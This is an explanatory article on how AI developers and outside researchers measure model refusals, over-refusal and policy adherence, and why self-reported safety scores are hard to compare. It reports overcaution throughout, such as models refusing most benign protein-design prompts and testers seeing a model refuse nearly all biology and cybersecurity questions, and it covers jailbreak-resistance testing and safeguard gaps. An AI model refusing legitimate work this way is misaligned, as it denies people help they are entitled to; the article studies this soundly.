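OpenAI also uses the helpfulness results to interpret its other scores. It warned that GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may get some of its high scores against jailbreaks because it tends to refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

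When a test measures what a model knows, a safe completion can look like ignorance. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge for creating biological threats, Astra scored 63.3%. OpenAI also counted refusals and safe completions as correct to get an upper bound on the model's ability. That raised the score to 90%, so Astra had evidently withheld a full answer on 16 of the 60.

### Different boundaries for different users

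A model's refusal boundary is the line between what it will help with and what it won't. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can move this boundary for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. For cybersecurity, the stricter setting rules out most of the dual-use help the standard policy allows. For biology, it makes the model give safe completions on a wider range of dual-use prompts.

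OpenAI reports a safe completion rate of 0.977 for Astra at the stricter biology boundary. Astra scored 0.970 on dual-use biology prompts under the standard policy. The two scores use different standards, because a detailed answer that passes for an ordinary user can fail for a flagged one. The small difference between them therefore doesn't show how much safer the stricter setting makes Astra.

Over-refusal also depends on who is asking. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is a "coarse tool" that may catch people doing valuable defensive work. If it flags a harmless security researcher and the model declines an ordinary dual-use question, the model has followed its stricter policy correctly but still refused a legitimate request.

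OpenAI moves the boundary the other way for approved defenders with Daybreak Blue access. The share of requests that its models completed changed enormously:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

(A proof-of-concept exploit demonstrates that attackers could really use a security flaw. Red-teaming means simulating attacks to find weaknesses.)

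Astra helped ordinary users with both tasks less often than Sol did, and helped approved users more often. If all red-teaming requests came from ordinary users, the overall completion rate would fall from 8% with Sol to 7.4% with Astra. If a tenth came from approved users, it would rise from 13.8% to about 14.4%. OpenAI therefore has to specify which users a published rate covers, or at least which access settings it tested. It does this in *Path to Astra* for results on developing exploits, which it labels as reflecting Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration".

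OpenAI can also move the boundary to compensate for a weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed adjusting both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models resisted jailbreaks less well. A higher refusal rate on those requests might then reflect a more cautious setting rather than a better ability to recognise attacks.

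The filters around a model also affect how often it refuses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants of the same model that have different safeguards. With OpenAI's external biology filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. The variants with full production safeguards refused every request. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that also refused every request in the test.

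## Do other developers' figures have the same problem?

Other developers also score their models by rules they write and revise themselves, and they report the results in such different forms that the numbers are hard to compare. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes rates for several models side by side. Google publishes the change from its previous model. Elon Musk's company xAI, which also trades as SpaceXAI, publishes the share of harmful requests its Grok models carry out.

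### Anthropic's harmless response rate

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

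The main figure in the September card is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests where the model's response did not facilitate the harm. The requests cover 16 areas of Anthropic's Usage Policy in seven languages. Refusals and safe redirections both count as harmless, so this is a form of adherence rate. The over-refusal rate comes from a second set of prompts, which are sensitive but legitimate requests in the same areas.

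Anthropic reports both rates for its API, which other companies build on, and for claude.ai, its own chat site. The model has no standing instructions in the API setting, while on claude.ai a system prompt gives it instructions in every conversation.

| Model | Harmless, API | Harmless, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
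| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | | 0.03% | |

Fable 5.1 has the lowest harmless rate of the five models on the API, but it nearly ties for the highest on claude.ai, where the system prompt cuts its failures from 5.33% to 0.47%. How its harmless rate compares with Opus 5's therefore depends on where people use it.

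Most of the gap between those two models on the API comes from requests about illegal drugs. In one case Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injection, then described in detail how to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades this test conservatively so that it sees more kinds of failure, and its grader flagged many such responses for their procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use. A developer whose policy encouraged harm-reduction advice might pass the same answers. Anthropic had already found Opus 5's responses longer and more detailed than it wanted in some harm-reduction conversations. Three weeks after Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a slightly lower harmless rate than Opus 5's, again mainly because of drug-related requests.

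According to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances to the test with that model. It also split self-harm and disordered eating into separate tests and merged two tests on child safety. Mythos Preview's harmless rate was 97.84%, 1.4 points below Opus 4.6's. The new category may account for some of that gap, since drugs have also lowered the rates of later Claude models.

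### How Anthropic explains changes in older scores

Anthropic prints new scores for its older models and notes that they differ from those in earlier cards "due to routine evaluation updates", but doesn't state how large the differences are or what it updated. For BBQ, a test of social bias, it reports that it upgraded its testing infrastructure before the launch and that older models' results shifted slightly. Anthropic doesn't mention policy in either note, whereas OpenAI has listed it since June 2026 as one cause of such differences.

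Some updates go beyond routine. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its multi-turn test on influence operations (campaigns that use fake accounts or other deception to sway opinion). The new test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. The simulated user reveals the deceptive purpose gradually, often through requests that look like ordinary work, such as debugging code or editing copy. Under the new grading criteria, partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as harmful even if the model stops before finishing the job. An unchanged model would probably score worse on this test than on the old one, even if Anthropic's policy against influence operations stayed the same.

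Anthropic also warns against comparing multi-turn scores across categories, because each category has its own rubric. On the API, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% of child-safety conversations and 60% of those about suicide and self-harm, but this doesn't necessarily mean it's worse at handling the second category.

The cards roughly show how much scores can vary by chance. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards that distinguish them. Their harmless rates on the API still differ by 0.15 points, and their scores for suicide and self-harm conversations are 58% and 54%. Both differences are well within Anthropic's stated margins of error.

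### Policy changes that Anthropic's rates miss

Several of Anthropic's main policy changes in 2026 concerned the safeguards around its models. Anthropic calculates the harmless and over-refusal rates without those safeguards, so the rates can't reflect the changes.

The tightening came in June, when Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer questions on certain topics in place of Fable 5. Anthropic had tuned these safeguards conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The system card for the same launch reported very low over-refusal on prompts related to Anthropic's Usage Policy. However, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers saw Fable 5 refuse nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity.

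Both findings can be correct, because the low rate is for the model, while the testers were using the product. It is also debatable whether a user who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 has been refused.

At the same launch, Anthropic also restricted help with developing frontier language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage of the system card in which Anthropic announces measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such requests. A grader that looks for refusals would record a deliberately weakened answer as compliance.

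*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The change mostly made enforcement more accurate and left the policy itself roughly the same. If Anthropic's June estimate still held, the cut affected at most a few percent of sessions. It may have been the most important change of the year for users who are biologists, but it did not change the model's published over-refusal rate.

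Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity rules too. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for users at every level of access, including the general public. Anthropic also adjusted Fable 5.1's safeguards to wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Neither change explains most of the fall in the API harmless rate from 96.94% to 94.67% in the table above. Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 to drugs, and the test bypasses the safeguards, so changing them can't have affected the result.

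### Google's differences without levels

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports automated safety test results as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro. On the main test of text responses, which measures adherence to Google's safety policies, the change is +0.10 percentage points.

As with OpenAI's 82%, the underlying rates are missing. A gain of 0.10 points would halve the violations of a model that started at 99.8%, but remove only one in a hundred if it started at 90%. The sign is also easy to misread. Google describes the numbers as changes in performance, so a plus sign should mean an improvement, but it labels this one "non-egregious", a word that would more naturally describe violations. The card marks improvements in green and regressions in red, but a reader who copies the number into a spreadsheet will lose the color.

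The change is also smaller than the 0.15-point difference between Anthropic's two results for a single underlying model. It may still be real, because Google's test may be larger and less noisy than Anthropic's, but only a very precise test could establish that.

Google's format has one advantage over a bare rate. It reports a difference between two models, which makes most sense if both took the same test, so it discourages readers from subtracting a number in an old card from one in a new card. The safety policies also appear to have stayed the same in this case. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry in an archive of companies' published terms, preserves a line in which Google refers readers of the 3.1 Pro card to the Gemini 3 Pro card for those policies. Since no change is documented between the two models, a policy change is unlikely to explain the 0.10-point difference.

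The format is less useful over several generations. Adding up the changes from successive cards gives the total change in behaviour only if Google kept its policy, prompts and grader the same throughout. Otherwise the changes are measured against different standards, and their sum doesn't measure the total change under any one of them.

### xAI's compliance rate

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, which Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed in August. It introduced a "response rate", the share of harmful queries that the model was willing to answer, and included results with xAI's refusal policy written into the system prompt.

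xAI kept using this test for the next eight months. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes the test as measuring willingness to help with serious crimes that the company's safety policy prohibits, such as creating or distributing child sexual abuse material. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reuse it. xAI's testing was much more consistent over this period than OpenAI's Production Benchmarks.

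The test was also narrow. In its December 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025) defines its "basic refusal policy" as declining requests that show a clear intent to commit crimes and risk severe harm to other people. Many of the requests that Anthropic tests, such as those about dieting or drug use, involve no severe harm to anyone else. A low response rate on xAI's set shows that Grok refuses the worst requests, but doesn't show which less serious requests it also refuses.

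By the time of Grok 4.20, in April 2026, the test had another weakness. xAI had trained the model in some domains with techniques similar to OpenAI's safe-completion training, but the test's grader still judged whether the model "assisted or refused", with no category for an answer that did some of both.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a compliance rate of 0.93% on harmful requests, down from 1.10% for Grok 4.5. xAI gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error, and doesn't state whether it ran Grok 4.5 again or copied the older score. It now describes the prompts as spanning its major policy categories, with intent that ranges from overt to well hidden. This sounds broader than serious crimes, so the run of comparable scores may have ended.

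In the same card, Grok's compliance rate fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on xAI's standard set of jailbreaks but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test.

The meaning of "compliance" also changes within the card. In the self-harm test, where the rate rose from 0.50% to 0.84%, a model also fails if it refuses without directing the user to help, or if it doesn't notice that a message implies a crisis. A bare refusal can therefore raise xAI's compliance rate for self-harm, though it would lower the rate in the general test.

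xAI seems to have tightened its rules on dual-use subjects. The basic policy of 2025 covered clear criminal intent. In 2026 xAI also reported how often Grok refuses the riskiest questions in an internal biology test, questions that it describes as non-malicious but potentially useful for biological harm. Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of these, compared with 83.3% for Grok 4.5. The framework does allow for stricter safeguards on top of the basic policy, so part of this may be a rule that xAI already had and had only now begun to measure.

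Text tests also don't measure how xAI handles images. In January 2026, while Grok was under investigation over explicit AI-generated pictures of women and children, the nonprofit Common Sense Media (2026) criticised xAI for putting a feature behind a paywall instead of removing it.

### Why the companies' own figures can't rank them

Take one dual-use request, in which a user asks an AI agent to test a website for security holes.

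Anthropic tests Claude as a coding agent on 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware, and 61 dual-use or benign ones, such as requests to test websites for vulnerabilities. It runs each prompt ten times and counts helping with the second group as success. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the others. Opus 5.5 helped with the dual-use and benign requests more often than any other model in its card, but it also refused the malicious requests least often.

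xAI counts dual-use requests the other way. HackerBench, its internal cybersecurity test, includes "borderline, dual-use, and harmful-intent requests that should be refused", along with benign tasks that a model should complete. xAI ran it on its own models and on three competitors, each with its standard safeguards:

| Model | Complied with harmful or dual-use requests | Refused benign requests |
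|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | 0.0% |

On this evidence, Grok 4.6 looks three to five times as careful as its competitors. But if the dual-use requests resemble Anthropic's, some of what xAI counts against Claude is behaviour that Anthropic trained it to show. xAI hasn't published the prompts, and its dual-use requests may be more dangerous than Anthropic's. It also doesn't separate them from the plainly harmful ones in these results, so readers can't tell how much of the 22.8% is help that Anthropic would be embarrassed by. (xAI corrected its HackerBench results five days after it first published the card.)

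An invented example shows how differently two models can behave when both score well. Two companies test their models on the same 100 security requests, of which 40 are dual-use and 60 are malicious. Company A's policy permits the dual-use requests, while Company B's forbids all 100. Judged by its own company's policy, each model makes one mistake in each group.

| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
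| Dual-use requests answered | 39 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Malicious requests answered | 1 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Adherence to A's policy | 98% | 60% |
| Adherence to B's policy | 60% | 98% |

Both companies can truthfully advertise 98% adherence, even though their models treat almost every dual-use request differently. If the companies swapped policies without changing their models, both scores would fall to 60%.

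Over-refusal rates don't show the difference either. If B's test of legitimate requests leaves out the dual-use ones, B's model can refuse every dual-use request and still have an over-refusal rate of zero. HackerBench is built this way, and Grok's 0.0% covers only requests that xAI considers benign. Anthropic's over-refusal rate for Fable 5.1 on the API is also 0%, but it covers a different set of requests, chosen under a different policy.

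The safeguards also complicate the comparison, because Anthropic measured its 98.4% on a model without them, while xAI tested Opus 4.8 with them. Fable 5.1's safeguards block some dual-use security work, so members of the public may be unable to get help that Anthropic counts as the right response in its test.

The two companies disagree about AI research as well as cybersecurity. xAI lists it among the legitimate uses it wants Grok to preserve, while Anthropic limits how much Claude helps with frontier model development. If a user asked both models for help training a large language model, a full answer from Grok and a deliberately limited one from Claude could each be what the developer intended.

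HackerBench tests every model on the same requests, unlike comparisons of separate system cards. But it still uses one company's view of what a model should refuse, and that company's models ranked first.

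## What do tests with fixed prompts show?

Outsiders can write their own test and give it, unchanged, to one model after another. The developer's policy then doesn't affect which prompts count or how the tester labels them. In the invented example with 400 requests, an outsider who kept using all 400 would have seen the compliance rate rise from 20% to 31.25%, while the company's published rate fell to 10%. A new policy can still affect such a result through training, but only if the model's answers change.

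### The same biology questions for 19 models

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) tested 19 models with 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts come in 47 sets of three, and within each set only the protein changes. In one set, the user wants a binder, a protein designed to attach to another protein. The benign prompt names a human protein, the borderline prompt names one from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use prompt names a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The researchers sorted proteins into these three levels by fixed rules, using official lists and public databases.

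Each model answered every prompt five times, with the same short system prompt. Other language models classified the responses, and none of them classified responses from a model made by its own company.

The test included three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus:

| Prompts refused | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
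| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. In about 700 matched trials, each refused only three times where the other answered. Opus 4.7 refused in 112 trials where Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered in one where Opus 4.6 had refused. Going by the most common response to each prompt, Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts than Opus 4.6, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. This result is too one-sided to be explained by chance or by a change in the test.

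The exact percentages still depend on the mix of tasks. The four Anthropic models in the test refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme. A test with more enzyme prompts would have produced higher over-refusal rates for all four models.

### Why refusal rates can rank models wrongly

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest refusal rate, 94.6%. It also refused 91.5% of the benign prompts, so it hardly distinguished dangerous work from harmless work. Weidener and colleagues argue that a safety test should measure this distinction, and they use a statistic called Youden's J:

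J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model's J score is 0 if it refuses every prompt or none, and 1 if it refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones. Kimi scored 0.038. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, though it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Opus 4.7 refused more prompts than Opus 4.6 but scored much lower, at 0.234 against 0.667. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the additional refusals could only be of benign ones.

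J has a weakness of its own, because it treats every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. A protein that binds to a toxin might be a step towards an antidote, and the researchers deliberately gave these prompts a legitimate research context. They also wrote 15 prompts without any such context that ask for help in making something more harmful, and they expect any well-aligned model to refuse these. If these prompts replace the dual-use ones in the formula, the ranking changes:

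| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Explicitly harmful refused | J, dual-use | J, explicitly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |

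Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks eighth on one version of the test and second on the other, with the same answers. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because it is harder. A developer whose policy permits research on toxin binders would have good reason to prefer the other version.

The measured refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. On dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers, which left out some of the substance, 64.3% of the time. Its refusal rate is 17% if those count as answers and 81% if they count as refusals. *RefusalBench* defines its main refusal rate in two ways. Both include outright refusals, but the definition in the methods section adds empty or off-topic responses, while the one in the results adds responses that deflect or change the task. For GPT-5.4 Mini on dual-use prompts, the rate is 31.0% under the first definition and 42.1% under the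 second.

### Labels are a policy too

A benchmark's labels work like a fixed content policy. Opus 4.7 refuses 23 more prompts regardless of how they are labeled, but calling that change a regression requires a view on which prompts a model should answer. Most people would probably share the researchers' view on ordinary human proteins, but other benchmarks contain harder cases.

*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) combines eight public sets of malicious-code prompts. It reports that checks on the original labels ranged from one author's manual review to no documented check. Five language models classified 4,748 of the 6,675 prompts as requests for working software, such as a program that records keystrokes, and 1,923 as requests for harmful security knowledge. Four of the sets consist almost entirely of software requests, while about half the prompts in the other four combined ask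 for knowledge. A model could therefore have quite different refusal rates on two sets that are both meant to measure the refusal of malicious code.

Requests for knowledge can go from harmful to permitted when a developer loosens its policy. OpenAI, for instance, now lets its models give a general overview of how car thieves work. A model that started giving this overview instead of refusing would follow its developer's policy more closely, but it would score worse on a benchmark that labels a question about car theft harmful and counts any answer as a failure.

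Other labels depend on who is asking. ASTRA, the largest of the eight sets, presents malicious requests as penetration tests, compliance audits or security research. OpenAI and Anthropic allow vetted users to do some work of this kind, so a refusal that is right for an anonymous user may be wrong for a vetted one.

The prompts in Scam2Prompt, another of the sets, never mention anything malicious, but a model might respond with code that links to a scam website. A careful model could answer all 1,377 prompts with clean code, so its refusal rate on this set should be close to zero.

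Over-refusal benchmarks have the same difficulty. To find refused requests for an experiment on persuasion, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks in August 2026. One of the benchmarks, PHTest, contains prompts that look harmful, with 2,027 labelled benign and 1,149 labelled controversial. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, refused 5.7% of the benign prompts and 20.1% of the controversial ones. Counting both groups as legitimate would raise Haiku's over-refusal rate from 5.7% to 10.9%.

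### Saturation and leakage

A frozen test also becomes less informative as models improve. Jordan found these rates of written refusals, which leave out requests that a filter stopped:

| Benchmark | Authors' label | Opus 5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Benign | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Benign | 6.2% | 32.8% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
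| FalseReject | Benign | 15.7% | 45.2% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful | 80.8% | 97.8% | 82.1% | 97.4% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 59.7% | 98.4% | 71.2% | 91.6% |

The models in the table refused between one and four of the 250 prompts in XSTest, an early over-refusal benchmark. If a developer loosened its policy now, its model's XSTest score could barely change. Scores still differ clearly between models on OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, which are harder.

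The lower refusal rates on the harmful benchmarks don't necessarily mean that a model gave dangerous help. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two judge models both classified it as one, and didn't count partial answers. GPT-5.6 Sol may have given safe completions to some of the HarmBench prompts it didn't refuse.

Public prompts can also leak into training data, because developers collect training text from papers and code repositories that contain copies of them. A model that has seen a test with its expected answers may do well on it and still mishandle similar questions. A near-zero refusal rate on XSTest could therefore come from better judgement or from familiarity with the prompts. Some of the overlap between tests and training data may be deliberate. FalseReject, for instance, is meant to help reduce over-refusal as well as measure it.

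Weidener and colleagues published their 141 main prompts but withheld the 15 explicitly harmful ones for safety reasons. Withholding them also makes leakage less likely, although each developer's servers received them when the test ran. The team built the prompts by inserting proteins from public databases into templates, so a tester could check for leakage by inserting different proteins and comparing the results. If a model answered the published benign prompts much more readily than equally harmless new ones, it would probably have learned the published ones.

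### Filters and written refusals

A request can fail at three points. An input filter can stop it before or while the model responds, the model can write a refusal, or an output filter can block the response after the model has written it. Jordan used records from the providers' APIs to distinguish these cases.

On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the prompts, and Anthropic's input filter blocked another 17.4%. The combined over-refusal rate was therefore 23.6%, with the filter responsible for nearly three quarters of it. If Anthropic switched off the filter without changing the model, the rate would fall to between 6.2% and 23.6%, depending on how many of the blocked prompts the model would refuse.

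On HarmBench, counting the filter's blocks makes Opus 5 look better rather than worse. Opus 5 itself wrote refusals to only 59.7% of these harmful prompts, compared with 98.4% for Haiku 4.5, but the filter stopped another 34.6%. That brings Opus 5's total to 94.3% and closes most of the gap between the two models.

Across all ten benchmarks, the input filter blocked 794 requests to Opus 5, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from sets labelled benign. Input filters blocked 146 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and none to Haiku 4.5. Output filters rarely acted, with four recorded cases in about 46,000 conversations.

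Filters may also explain the rise in refusals with Opus 4.7. Weidener and colleagues describe the rise as a tightening of policy, but they tested through Anthropic's API, where responses depend on both the model and any filters around it. On the 15 explicitly harmful prompts, every refusal by a Claude model came from a filter. In a follow-up with four system prompts, filters produced most of the Claude refusals. The two Claude models' overall refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points across those system prompts, while those of three models from other companies varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A filter that ignores the system prompt would produce this stability.

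The researchers also point out that 99.8% of Claude's refusals in the main test had the same recorded reason, "safety policy". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they assigned that reason automatically to responses blocked by a filter.

Anthropic may have decided to forbid more biology work when it released Opus 4.7. It may instead have kept its policy but used a less accurate filter, or trained the model to be more cautious than intended. Any of these would produce more refusals on the same 141 prompts. The researchers tested all three versions of Opus in May 2026, so their results may not reflect how Anthropic served the older two when they were new.

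### Repeating Wikipedia

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, avoided most of the disagreement over labels by using text that almost any policy would allow. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues, saved one version of each, and asked models to repeat the articles with a prompt that began "repeat after me:". In the summer of 2025 they set up a system to rerun the test about every two weeks. The system counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't repeat" or if the API returned a safety error.

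GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, but most of the difference seems to concern long texts rather than sensitive topics. Text length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%. Dai and colleagues take the overall difference as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less.

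However, the reasons models give for refusing may be wrong. GPT-4.1 cited length when it declined to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated a longer one in more than 380 cases.

The count also misses refusals that don't use the expected phrases. GPT-5 sometimes agreed to repeat an article and then stopped partway through, and models sometimes offered a version with passages removed. Searching for phrases can also count answers as refusals. When Jordan tried a standard list of opening phrases, the search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judge models, because GPT-5 mini often begins with a refusal and then answers. Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by compiling a separate list for each model from its responses.

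Repeating the test allowed the researchers to look for changes in models whose names stayed the same. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 showed no such rise, which is evidence against OpenAI having introduced a new rule for all its models. On 2 September, GPT-5 refused two of the ten articles on abortion, after refusing none before. It cited dangerous procedural details and medical instructions. The next day, Texas lawmakers passed a bill against mailing abortion pills. About a week later, GPT-4.1 refused three of the ten articles.

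Chance could produce some of these jumps, because there were so few articles per topic and only one attempt at each. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 refused 173 articles on some dates and repeated them on others. The researchers therefore ran several prompts another 100 times each on GPT-4.1. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular tests.

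These reruns show that by September GPT-4.1 was reliably refusing to repeat some articles on abortion. They don't show whether it would have repeated them in August, because the researchers had no similar set of 100 attempts from before the apparent change. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals probably increased, but they can only speculate about the Texas bill's role, and OpenAI had announced no change of policy.

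The researchers could isolate the cause better with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate tool that flags harmful text, because they gave it the articles directly and no chatbot had to write an answer. A version they date to July 2024 flagged 0.3% of the articles, while the version in use in the summer of 2025 flagged 2.4%, mostly for violence. One flagged article described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and their daughter. Since the text was the same, the filter must have changed. OpenAI may have wanted it to flag more descriptions of violence, or the new version may simply have been more sensitive.

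## Is it fair to score a model by its developer's current rules?

Fixed prompts can show whether a model's answers have changed, but someone still has to decide which answers are acceptable. In system cards the developer decides, using whatever rules it currently has. The criticism of this practice has four steps:

1. Developers offer the percentage as evidence that a model is safe.
2. The percentage measures how well the model conforms to the developer's own rules.
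3. The developer can change those rules.
4. A better percentage therefore doesn't have to mean less harm.

Different critics have argued for different steps. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Their co-author Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, wrote about the company's adult-content plan in the New York Times in October 2025. In the condensed version of that essay, published by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, Adler argues that OpenAI had given little evidence of reducing the mental health risks it claimed to have dealt with. Adler also accuses Anthropic of softening its safety commitments to make them easier to meet, which is the third step applied to a different set of rules.

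The programmer and blogger Simon Willison complains that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 card gives "vanishingly little detail" about the Production Benchmarks beyond the names of the categories. He doesn't accuse OpenAI of choosing easy rules, but readers who can't see the rules or the prompts can't tell what the model is conforming to.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism in *Safetywashing*, a term they use for presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. They found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with how capable a model is. The term seems to fit here too, since in both cases something other than safety may be raising the score. But unlike a capability gain, a rule change can raise the score without any change to the model, so their data don't show how often rule changes mislead anyone.

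### What the defenders dispute

One defence is that the percentage is meant to measure whether a model follows its developer's rules, not how much harm it causes. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should, at a minimum, satisfy its developer's own published rules, even when the developer's own model is the judge. A developer can't control what people do with an answer, but it can train its model to follow a rule, and outsiders can reasonably hold it to that. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, since they want auditors to check companies against their own stated policies as well as regulations and industry best practice.

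This defence rejects the first step, so it works only if developers present the score as a test of conformity. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) does so, and separates its tests of ideal behaviour from OpenAI's older safety tests, which focus on harms. The disallowed-content scores are harder to defend this way, because OpenAI publishes them in safety reports.

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that publishing rules limits how freely a developer can change them, because every change has to be explicit. It also argued that a public text helps people tell whether a surprising behaviour is "a bug or a feature". It wants to keep revising the Model Spec without making it "an unstable moving target". Its argument is good for the Spec, whose versions anyone can compare, but weaker for the disallowed-content scores, which depend partly on internal policies that outsiders can't read.

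Other defenders accept that the rules change and argue that the new ones are better. Jang (2025), who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the company's looser image rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. An earlier model, which lacked clear guidelines, had refused requests to make a person in a picture look heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian. Jang thought these refusals wrongly implied that such features were offensive. Jang expected people to accuse OpenAI of "lowering its safety standards" and replied that updating a policy in response to real-world feedback isn't a failure.

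If the newly permitted requests were harmless, the revised score is a better guide to harm than the old one. For example, one of OpenAI's rules told models to respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that automated judges applying this rule failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. If OpenAI rewrote the rule to allow those instructions, the models' scores would rise without any change in their behaviour, and the higher scores would be more accurate.

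The fourth step still holds in this example, since the models would do exactly as much good or harm as before. But the example shows that a score raised by a rule change can be deserved. Whether it is depends on the rule. According to Adler, OpenAI banned erotica in 2021 because intense attachments to chatbots could endanger people with mental health problems, not because erotica itself was the problem. Lifting that ban is harmless only if those people are now safe, which a conformity score doesn't measure.

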